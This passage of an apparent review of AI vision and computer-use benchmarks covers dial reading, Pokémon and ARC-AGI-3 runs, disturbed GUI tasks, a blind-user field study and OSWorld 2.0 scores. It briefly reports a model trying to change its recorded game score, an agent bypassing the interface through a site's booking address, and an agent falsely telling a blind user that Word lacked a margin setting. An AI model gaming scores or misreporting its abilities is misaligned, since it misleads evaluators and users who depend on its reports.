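The "10:10" habit is the clearest evidence for a shortage of varied images. The scores on Roman numerals are also consistent with this. At ClockBench's launch, models read only 3.2% of clocks with Roman numerals correctly, even though a person can tell the time from the hands alone. Training data may also explain why Molmo2-8B beat the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on clocks but not on gauges, since the developers of the first Molmo had made a special collection of synthetic clocks for training. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) trained a specialized network on synthetic clocks to read real ones, although they also designed it to straighten the clock face first.

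The letter scale is the best evidence that models read angles poorly. Advertisements can't have taught a model which letter to expect, and the letters and angles were the same for every pointer length, so only the distance between the tip and the letters changed. But a model might have learned to follow a line if it had seen enough short pointers in training, so a shortage of training images could still be the underlying cause.

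Models also struggle with straight scales, so angles can't be the whole problem either. *StateBind* (Mu and Zheng, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo on 128 photographs from MeasureBench, mostly of instruments such as thermometers and rulers, and asked them to choose between two readings. The majority choice was right 75.5% of the time, and 91.1% when the researchers drew both readings on the scale. Telling the models the unit, the direction of the scale and the value of each tick didn't help. Doubao located the pointer or liquid level to within one tick in 63% of images, but placed the scale's numbers that accurately in only 24%. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 42%.

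The results suggest that models have trouble linking a position to a value, and that angles are one case of this. When a model can't make the link, skewed training images influence which wrong answer it gives. Hu and colleagues argue that the way a model represents dials matters more than how many it has seen. But their remedy included training on hundreds of thousands of generated dials, so it can't show which matters more.

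A better test would be to train a model on many varied clocks and then give it the letter scale with short pointers. If it improved on both, a lack of suitable training images would be the more likely cause. If it improved only on clocks, it would not have learned to read angles in general. In MeasureBench, training on generated instruments more than tripled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar images but added only 5 points on photographs, which looks more like the second outcome.

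### Newer models

Developers have started to work on this weakness. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added instrument reading to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for controlling robots, after working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The model's successor reads more kinds of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

Moving dials were still difficult for general models in early 2026. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and two faster models on videos of moving gauges. It found that the models had limited ability to follow the needle or interpret the scale, and judged them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

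The closest evidence for the newest models comes from scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 tasks and tools for inspecting images and running code. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 64% of the tasks correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved two fewer. Models might well read dials better when they can crop an image or measure it with code, but these tasks don't test that separately.

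### What a dial can tell us about software screens

A custom dial tests whether a model can turn a position into a value when no text gives the answer. Models need this skill to use some software. A volume slider may have no number beside it, and a monitoring dashboard may show pressure or server load as a needle. A model that misreads short pointers on a plain white background will probably misread them on a dashboard too, where the dial is smaller and surrounded by other elements.

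A low score is much less useful for predicting how well a model can find and press buttons. Most buttons have a label or a familiar icon, and a click anywhere inside the button works, whereas an answer one tick away on a gauge may be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave the exact time even on Hu and colleagues' clean clocks, but it completed most of AnyAppBench's AndroidWorld tasks in the original apps with the help of an accessibility tree.

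A new clock face is less novel than a new program because it still has hands, a center and twelve hours, and anyone who knows the convention can read it immediately. An unfamiliar program may have controls whose purpose a user can discover only by trying them. Dial tests use still images and require a single answer, so they can't show whether a model would learn from the results of pressing a control.

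## Tests on video games

A dial test ends with the model's answer, but in a video game each move changes the picture, so misreading the screen can affect later moves. If an agent mistakes a bed for a staircase and walks up to it, nothing happens, and its next moves show whether it has noticed the mistake. Games also have their own symbols, perspective and controls. A few dark pixels may represent a doorway, the ground may appear from above while the people on it appear from the front, and the same button may do different things in a menu and on a path.

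### Pokémon Red in 2025

In Pokémon Red, the player walks around a world of square tiles, talking to people and collecting creatures. The anonymous *Research Notes* (2025) tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the game, using nearly the same harness (the software that connects a model to a game) for each. It judged their vision "really bad".

The first room has a staircase in the back right corner. The models usually headed for the bed or a plant, saying the stairs were there, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones. They confused people with one another and with balls on the ground. They also mistook open ground for a building and searched it for a door. In a separate public run, Claude could not tell a tree that the player can cut down from the ordinary trees around it. The author thinks this ended its progress.

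The models made these mistakes despite a lot of help from the harness:

- An overlay printed coordinates on the screenshot and colored the tiles red if they were impassable, cyan if they were passable and maroon if a person stood there.
- A line of text, taken from the game's memory, named the current location.
- A navigation tool walked the character to any tile on the screen that the model picked.
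- The model could save labels for places it had visited, and a second model gave hints when the first seemed stuck.

With the overlay, the models had to interpret much less of the picture themselves, and the author considered it necessary for even vaguely competent navigation. Without the location name, the models made up a location and acted on it.

The models also failed for reasons other than poor vision. When the author replaced the screenshot with an exact map of the walls from the game's memory, the models still couldn't draw a usable map of the area. In another run, o3 recorded the wrong position for some balls on a table and searched there for hundreds of actions, although the screen showed they were elsewhere. The notes describe informal runs and give few counts, so they are better evidence of which mistakes the models made than of how often they made them.

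### Pokémon from screenshots alone

Claude had finished Pokémon Red by May 2026. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, and to tools such as one for saving screenshots to look at later. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory.

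Anthropic didn't say how many steps or attempts its Pokémon run took. It also didn't release the harness, so Qingze Hu built a similar one for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* (2026). Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or update the notes. The game was a Chinese fan translation and kept running while the model generated each response.

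Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The run supports Anthropic's account of how the model played, but Hu stopped it at 2,000 turns, so it doesn't show that the model could finish the game. Even so, this is a large improvement over 2025, when models with a color-coded overlay had trouble leaving a bedroom. Some of the improvement may come from FireRed's graphics, which are more detailed than Red's and could be easier to read.

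### Familiar text and familiar images

A model may have read guides to a game's route and story, and it may have seen pictures of the game's people, buildings and terrain. The 2025 runs show that reading guides can help little if the model hasn't seen such pictures. All three models knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook an assistant in his laboratory for him and wasted hundreds of actions as a result.

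Fable 5 made much better use of what it had read. At turn 78, it noted that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game didn't mention this item for another 141 turns, so the name must have come from training, even though Hu had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Finishing FireRed from screenshots therefore shows that a model can follow a route it largely knows, which is easier than finding its way through an unknown world.

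Hu also tried Pokémon Crystal with the same model and harness. Fable 5 spent 763 turns, including restarts, without getting past one early route. Hu attributes this to the model's vaguer memory of Crystal and rules out vision, because the model and the language were the same. But Crystal was made for an older console with a coarser picture, so vision could still have played a part. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports faster progress in Sapphire than in FireRed. The model remembered the two games about equally well, but the instructions had changed, so the speeds aren't strictly comparable.

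*The Brave Wanderer* (2026) provides a better comparison. Hu had Fable 5 play Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, which fans released in January 2026. The game reuses at least one location from FireRed, so the model had probably seen similar pictures but no guide to the game. Each run below lasted 2,000 turns.

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, as human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
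| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Text generated, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |

The count of "blocked" exaggerates the difference because the model also wrote much more in the second game. Relative to the amount of text, the model used the word about twice as often in that game as in the first.

At turn 456, Fable 5 said that a red-roofed building looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, and walked past it. More than a thousand turns later, a quest sent it to that town's Pokémon Center, and it couldn't find the way back. It had recognized the building, so the failure was in memory or mapping. The missing guide may not account for the whole difference in progress, because the new game also begins in a difficult maze and Hu ran each game only once.

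Hu plans to rearrange FireRed's map without changing its look, which would make the memorized route misleading. Redrawing the game in a new art style while keeping its map and story would test vision more directly, because the guide would still be correct and only the pictures would be unfamiliar.

Researchers can also alter a game's text to check for memorization. Hu, Huo and colleagues (*Lmgame Bench*, 2026) tested models on Ace Attorney, a courtroom game that consists mostly of dialogue. Models whose output was closer to the game's published script did better. This correlation weakened when the team changed the names, rewrote the background and prompted the models to reason.

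### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games played on a 64×64 grid in 16 colors. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. To keep the games entirely unfamiliar, the designers avoid letters, numbers, recognizable symbols and similarities to existing games. People could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

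The score rewards efficiency as well as success. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula for a completed level as min(1.15, (h/a)²), where h is the number of actions a typical person needs and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as a typical person scores 0.25 on that level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

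Scores rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

These scores measure vision only if the models received images. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a harness may send the grid as a picture, as symbols, as a list of objects or as a combination of these, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which. A model that receives the grid as 4,096 numbers doesn't need to read an image. A harness that sends pictures has to enlarge them, because at one pixel per cell the whole grid would fill only four 32×32 patches.

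Whether a model succeeds can depend on the form in which it receives a game. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms, with the same prompt template. A typical person needs about ten actions to complete the level.

| What the model received | Actions used | Credit for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200–300, not completed | 0% |
| Picture | 12–24 | 17–69% |
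| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 | 69% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 | 115% (the maximum) |

The credit is calculated from the formula. Banwait reports ranges even though each condition had only one trial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between failing after 200 actions and finishing within 24 is large. For this model, turning the numbers into a picture made the level easier, so a low score on a number grid could understate how well a model would do with images.

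On a harder level, Gemini used up its actions on irrelevant objects when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when Banwait told it what each object did. Banwait interprets this as a failure of perception, but the extra information included rules that no single picture could show. In a related test, Banwait's software reconstructed the grid perfectly in 23 games, but its guesses about the objects' purposes were right only 6 to 50% of the time. This fits the foundation's stated aim of testing reasoning rather than perception.

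The November scores are therefore good evidence that models can work out new rules, but they are evidence about vision only if the harness sent the models pictures.

Even these games may become more familiar to models over time. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colors, although the prompt didn't give the code. The model had evidently learned the format in training. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and GPT-5.5 scored 99.99% on those with an adapted setup. Results on the hidden games are therefore better evidence of how models handle something new.

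### Playing with and without help reading the screen

Other benchmarks keep the game fixed and give the model help with the screen. *StarBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used battles from Honkai: Star Rail, a role-playing game in which characters take turns to attack. In one condition, the model received only a screenshot and had to click targets and press keys. In the other, it named a character, a move and a target, and software carried out the action. A detector located the people and enemies, and a text reader supplied details such as remaining health.

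The table shows the average share of battles won against five bosses, with eight attempts at each.

| Player | Screenshot only | Tools without text reader | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 32.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

People won 94% of the battles, and random moves with the tools won 5%. When the models had only screenshots, their most common mistake was clicking in the wrong place. The game then attacked its default target, usually with the weakest move.

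The first set of tools both located objects and did the clicking, so it's unclear which contributed more to the rise from 0%. The text reader's effect is clearer because adding it nearly tripled GPT-4o-mini's success rate while the detector and controls stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues found that without the text reader, models misread small text and failed to heal characters who were low on health. The software had also shrunk the screenshots to fit each model, which may have made the text harder to read.

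All three models date from 2024. Fable 5's progress in FireRed suggests that a current model would win at least some StarBench battles from screenshots, although StarBench requires accurate clicks and FireRed requires only button presses.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison across six games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros. and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Without the harness, 40% of runs by models that accept images did no better than random play. For the grid games, the harness reads the board from the game's data and gives the model a table of objects and positions. With the full harness, scores rose well above random play.

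That harness can also give the model a memory of earlier turns, so better perception may not explain the whole gain. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) tests the perception and memory aids separately and finds that their contributions vary by game.

In Super Mario Bros., models could correctly describe a pipe and plan to jump over it but still choose the wrong jump length. They received only one image after each action, so they often couldn't tell how high the previous jump had gone. A tester who looked only at the score might blame the model's vision for a failure caused by information missing from the harness's input.

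### Asking what is on the screen

A tester can also ask a model about a still image of a game. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) uses LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about five board games, including Catan and Carcassonne. The images show scenes staged in a computer simulator of a tabletop. The simplest questions, such as how many crowns appear on a set of tiles, can be answered by looking carefully at the image, without knowing the rules.

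| Type of question | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the picture | 63% | 96.7% |
| How the rules apply to it | 36% | 89.1% |
| Which moves would be best | 8% | 82.2% |

The nine models included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are now about a year old. The best model scored about 76% on the first type of question. The games are popular and their rules are easy to find online, but knowing the rules doesn't help with counting crowns. The later types of question also require reading the picture, so some wrong answers about rules and moves probably came from misreading the board.

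In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle movement, using 20 fast Atari games. They explained the rules and controls to each model and paused the game while it decided what to do. They also asked multiple-choice questions about frames from ten of the games. Perception questions are about a single frame, such as how many fish are visible, and motion questions are about a sequence of frames, such as whether an object is moving left or right.

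| Model and reasoning setting | Perception | Motion | Choosing the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 85% | 47% | 65% |

Across models and settings, perception scores ranged from 61 to 100% and motion scores from 47 to 74%. There are only 20 questions of each type, each asked five times, so one question is worth five percentage points. Some questions offer only a few choices, so a model can guess the answer. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can identify everything it is asked about in a still frame but misjudge where things are going.

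Good perception didn't make the models strong players. For 16 of the 20 games, Fu and colleagues compared the models with specialized programs, each trained to play only that game. The specialized programs came first in 14.

Some mistakes came from earlier screenshots in the prompt. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the chicken's right after it had passed to the left. The description matched older frames in the same prompt. Fu and colleagues retested cases where models had misjudged positions. The error persisted in 39.3% of cases with the full history and in 10.7% with only the current frame. These percentages fit 11 and 3 cases out of 28, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that keeps many old screenshots may therefore act on an outdated one, even if it could read the current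 one correctly.

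## Disturbed tasks and records of real use

On an ordinary computer, the screen can change for reasons unrelated to the task, such as an advert covering a button, a page loading late or a call coming in. GUI-Perturbed can't test how an agent copes with such events because each item ends after one click. Researchers have therefore begun to introduce these disruptions into whole tasks and to record how agents perform in everyday use.

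### How RealGUINoise disturbs a task

*RealGUINoise* tests seven agents on 207 everyday tasks, 172 on websites and 35 in Android apps. Each agent tries each task on its platform six times, three in a normal version of the site or app and three in a disturbed one. The request and the condition for success are the same in both versions.

To make the disturbed versions, the researchers saved copies of sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC and added scripts that interfere with the page. For the phone tasks, they changed the source code of five open-source apps. They sort the resulting 42 types of disturbance into four kinds:

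- Visual disturbances change what the agent sees, for example by enlarging text, rotating the screen or covering part of it.
- Temporal disturbances change when information appears, as when a page loads slowly or a call interrupts.
- Behavioral disturbances change how the interface responds to an action.
- Logical disturbances make the content misleading, ambiguous or contradictory.

None of these is meant as an attack, though some, such as a fake search bar, might fool a person too. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks to confirm that they were still possible.

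Six of the agents run on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use runs on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also judges whether each run succeeded, based on the recorded steps. In a pilot study, its judgments matched people's in 94.4% of cases. That percentage is consistent with 34 of 36 cases, so the pilot was probably small.

### Fewer tasks solved, by different routes

An agent gets credit for a task if at least one of its three tries succeeds. By this measure, all seven agents did worse in the disturbed versions, with relative drops of 13.8% to 78.6%. The table shows four of them.

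| Agent | Platform | Normal | Disturbed | Net drop | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 points | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 points | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 points | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 points | 78.6% |

Relative falls exaggerate the differences between some agents. WebVoyager and Self-Operating Computer lost about the same number of points, but WebVoyager started much lower, so its relative fall was larger. The largest fall, AppAgent's, comes from a test of only 35 phone tasks, in which it went from 14 solved to three. Mobile-Agent-E went from 14 to nine. Both agents use GPT-5.5, so the difference between them probably comes from the software around the model.

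Counting a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds also hides some of the damage. Suppose an agent's chance of success on each try falls from 50% to 40%. If the tries are independent, its score falls only from 87.5% to 78.4%. Someone who asks the agent to do a task once would see the larger drop, from 50% to 40%.

The disturbances also made agents less safe. Before the test, annotators listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task. The share of runs that avoided them fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

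The researchers measure how far a disturbance changes an agent's route by comparing the disturbed run with a normal run of the same task. They count the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, then divide by the number of steps in the normal run to get the action difference rate. If a normal run takes five steps and the disturbed run adds one to close a pop-up, the rate is 1/5, or 0.2. The rate can exceed 1 when the disturbed run is much longer.

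The agents' average rates ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, so agents often reached the goal by quite a different route. The disturbance may not have caused all of this difference, because an agent can also take different routes in two normal runs. A low rate is not necessarily good. AppAgent had the lowest rate and solved the fewest disturbed tasks, perhaps because it gave up early, while Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate and solved the most.

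### Visual disturbances and the ten-step limit

Visual disturbances did the least harm to task completion, although they changed the agents' routes the most.

| Kind of disturbance | Relative fall in tasks solved | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioral | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | 16.0% | 1.15 |

An overall score on disturbed tasks is a poor measure of how well an agent reads an unfamiliar-looking screen, because much of the loss comes from bad timing, unexpected responses and misleading content. Even the visual disturbances pose different problems, since an agent has to notice and dismiss an advert that covers a button but only has to read enlarged text.

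Results for single disturbances are less reliable because dividing 207 tasks among 42 types leaves only about five tasks for each. With either an incoming call or a notification banner, agents failed every task they had completed in the normal version, while greyscale with blur and a washed-out night display had almost no effect. Five tasks are enough to suggest that a call is worse than a washed-out screen, but not to rank disturbances with similar effects.

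The researchers also looked for links between an agent's design and its results. Agents that choose a point on the screen lost relatively little performance under visual disturbances, while several that choose from a list of elements lost more. The agents differ in many other ways, so the researchers treat this pattern as exploratory.

Every run ended after at most ten steps. Closing a pop-up or waiting for a page uses up a step, so an agent that understood the disturbance could still run out of steps before finishing. In the pilot study, people finished every sampled task within ten steps, but agents often take detours that people don't. Some agents can also perform several actions in one step, so the limit is looser for them. Repeating the test with a limit of 30 steps would show how many of the failed runs only needed more steps.

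### Eight blind users and 1,258 commands

In RealGUINoise, the researchers chose both the tasks and the disturbances. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), the tasks came from eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. This study recorded what happened when people handed the work to an agent, whereas FingerTip 20K recorded people operating their phones themselves.

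The participants normally use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. They gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, mostly Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The agent ran on GPT-5 through a prototype called OLLA, which let participants follow the agent's actions without seeing the screen. The model received an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, so this does not test vision alone.

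GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. On another 34%, it completed an average of about two-thirds of the necessary steps before going wrong. The researchers later gave the same commands to four other models in freshly opened programs. Claude Sonnet completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet could be due to chance.

Annotators looked for the causes of each failure, and one failure could have several. In 24.6% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts, the model acted on something that wasn't there, such as a control with an invented name. In 21.4%, it didn't find an option that it could have reached through a menu or dialog box. For instance, when asked for a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the largest size in Word's quick menu instead of opening the dialog for bigger tables. In another case, the agent told the user that Word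 had no setting for custom margins. Unlike a sighted person, who could check the menu, a blind user may have little choice but to believe the agent.

The failures most relevant to unfamiliar software came from relying on learned procedures. Some commands that worked in Word failed in OneNote because the model followed Word's procedure. Learned procedures could also cause errors in Word itself. When asked to insert a comment, the model looked under the Review tab, as Microsoft's instructions advise, although the option was available under Home. GPT-5 relied on a learned procedure in 17.1% of its unsuccessful attempts, compared with about 8% for the other four models. More knowledge of popular software may make a model more likely to assume that a similar program works the same way, although five models are too few to establish this.

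Kodandaram and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 49.8 to 55.3% for the 52.5% figure, but this treats the commands as independent although they came from only eight people. The participants also avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and some stopped asking for kinds of work that had failed before. For example, some gave up on editing tasks in OneNote after the agent had struggled with formatting in Word. The success rate for everything they wanted done could well be lower. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably do better with the same prototype.

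### Current scores on ordinary benchmarks

Current models score far higher on short tests than models from early 2025. When ScreenSpot-Pro launched, the best score was 18.9%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports hit rates of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OSWorld tests whole tasks on a desktop computer. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 361 tasks, about 8% of which are impossible, and the agent should say so when given one of these. The top models scored about 30% in July 2025, according to Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026). By August 2026, the best agent on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, had reached 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% without an accessibility tree. Both figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy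 of the official rankings. The site gentic.news puts the human baseline at about 72%. The improvement is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the tasks have changed over time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and copying personal details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

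The benchmark produces two scores, which people often confuse. Epoch AI explains that strict completion counts only the tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. If the checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that passed 26 out of 27 in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero.

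The 20.6% from June and the 72.6% that OpenAI reported in September measure different things. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score from a later release of the benchmark and covers only tasks that work without internet access. The closest comparison is between 54.8% and 72.6%, though those scores come from different sets of tasks.

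Newer results appear on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, and in a list by Steel.dev.

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all 108 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | August release, offline tasks |
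| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top of the leaderboard in early December |

The best strict score has more than doubled since June, although changes in the tasks and grading may account for part of the rise. The two runs of Claude Opus 5, both at maximum effort, differ by 13 points, and the leaderboard gives no reason for the gap. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

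GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have no published OSWorld 2.0 scores. Snorkel AI lists them at 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. But that benchmark is a weaker test of screen use, because graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0*.

### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

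OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best computer-use model in the world, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's measurements give the speed claim some support. In a simulation of its speed, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, while people need a median of about 96 minutes per task on the full set. But the model didn't finish all of those tasks correctly, so the times alone exaggerate its advantage.

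Steelman Labs, a start-up developing its own approach, takes the opposite view in *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026). It mainly argues that agents often avoid the interface. To book a hotel room in OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-5.5 found in the website's code the address to which the site sends bookings and submitted the booking there directly. It wrote a program to combine two pictures instead of using the image editor. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change its recorded score rather than play.

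The benchmark's own records partly support this argument. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to websites. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted 37% to these methods and another 37% to clicking and typing in the interface. Steelman Labs claims that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, which fits GPT-5.5 much better than Claude. A score earned by bypassing the interface is weak evidence of how well the model reads screens, though a user may not care how a room gets booked. The shortcut also isn't available everywhere. For example, an agent working on a remote computer through a video feed may have only the picture to use.

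Critics of the high scores disagree about what holds agents back. Steelman Labs blames weak control of the interface. It cites WebGames, a set of simple tasks that require quick reactions and precise movements. People succeed at them more than 95% of the time, and models far less often. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes instead that agents carry out single actions well but forget requirements, overlook new information, guess when they should ask and fail to check their work. Less than 7% of the agents' effort went to recovering from mistakes.

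The second explanation fits more of the evidence, at least for screens that stay still. GPT-6 Astra hit 92.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so it is unlikely to be generally bad at finding controls. The explanation may fit less well when screens move or change, since temporal disturbances did the most harm in RealGUINoise. Agents that work mainly through code also have fewer chances to misclick, so their records could fail to show some weakness in using the interface.

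Part of the dispute is about what "solved" means. The best agents score above the human baseline on OSWorld's short tasks, but by the strict measure they still leave most of the work incomplete on workflows that take a person more than an hour. Import AI predicted in July that scores on the longer tasks would climb as they had on the original benchmark, and so far they have.

Neither side has much direct evidence about unfamiliar software. The optimists' best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation notes that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and calls this progress in solving novel environments. But the games have no menus, forms or small text.

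OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to ordinary software. Its 31 websites include a travel-booking site and an old-fashioned expenses portal that the researchers host themselves, so the exact pages were new when the benchmark came out. But many of the sites imitate well-known services, and no task appears in both a familiar and an unfamiliar version. Steelman Labs argues that success on older benchmarks doesn't carry over to real interfaces, but it doesn't report that comparison either. AnyAppBench does, but its results are for models that are now several releases old. Running GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on it with only screenshots and no way to write code would test the disputed point, which is whether current models do worse on unfamiliar interfaces.

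## Telling failures of sight from failures of knowledge and planning

If a test showed that a current model does worse on unfamiliar software, its developers would need to find out why. Suppose an agent has to send an invoice from an accounting program it has never used, and archives the invoice instead. It may have misread the icon on the archive button. It may have seen the icon clearly without knowing what the button does. Or it may have decided to archive the invoice before sending it, not realizing that the program can't send archived invoices. Sharper screenshots would help an agent that misreads icons but not one that plans badly.

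### Asking about the interface separately

One approach is to ask a model about an interface without having it operate anything. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, collected 3,483 such questions about 292 applications on phones, computers and the web. They divide the knowledge an agent needs into three kinds:

- Interface knowledge covers what a control does, what the layout means and what state the program is in, such as whether a switch is on.
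- Interaction knowledge covers which action a control needs, such as a click or a double-click, and what the action will do.
- Procedure knowledge covers the order of the steps in a task and how to tell when the task is finished.

People wrote the first interface questions, and GPT-5 added more. The researchers dropped any question that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could answer without the screenshot, and people checked the rest. The interaction questions come from recordings of software use. The model being tested is shown a screen with an action marked on it and picks the screen that follows, or is shown two consecutive screens and picks the action that led from the first to the second. In the procedure questions, the model puts shuffled steps in order or judges from screenshots whether a task is complete. To create unfinished examples, the researchers removed the last screenshot from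 some successful recordings.

Most questions offer a few possible answers, and red boxes or dots mark the relevant part of the screen so that the model doesn't have to find it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12 models.

| Question | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a control does | 84.1 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
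| What the layout means | 88.4 | 82.6 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| What state the program is in | 83.0 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| What an action will do | 74.8 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 22.2 |
| Which type of action took place | 76.0 | 70.2 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Exactly where, or with what input | 45.8 | 43.3 | 39.3 | 34.3 |
| Whether the task is complete | 69.5 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 38.7 |
| The order of the steps | 95.5 | 91.6 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
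| All questions | 73.3 | 66.5 | 45.2 | 44.3 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 12 models tested, which did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The stronger models could nearly always put the steps of a task in order but were much less reliable at judging whether a task was complete. UI-TARS-1.5 did better than its parent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions about procedure but worse on every type of question about the interface. Shi and colleagues suggest that training it to complete whole tasks made it worse at following quiz instructions, so it may not have lost the knowledge.

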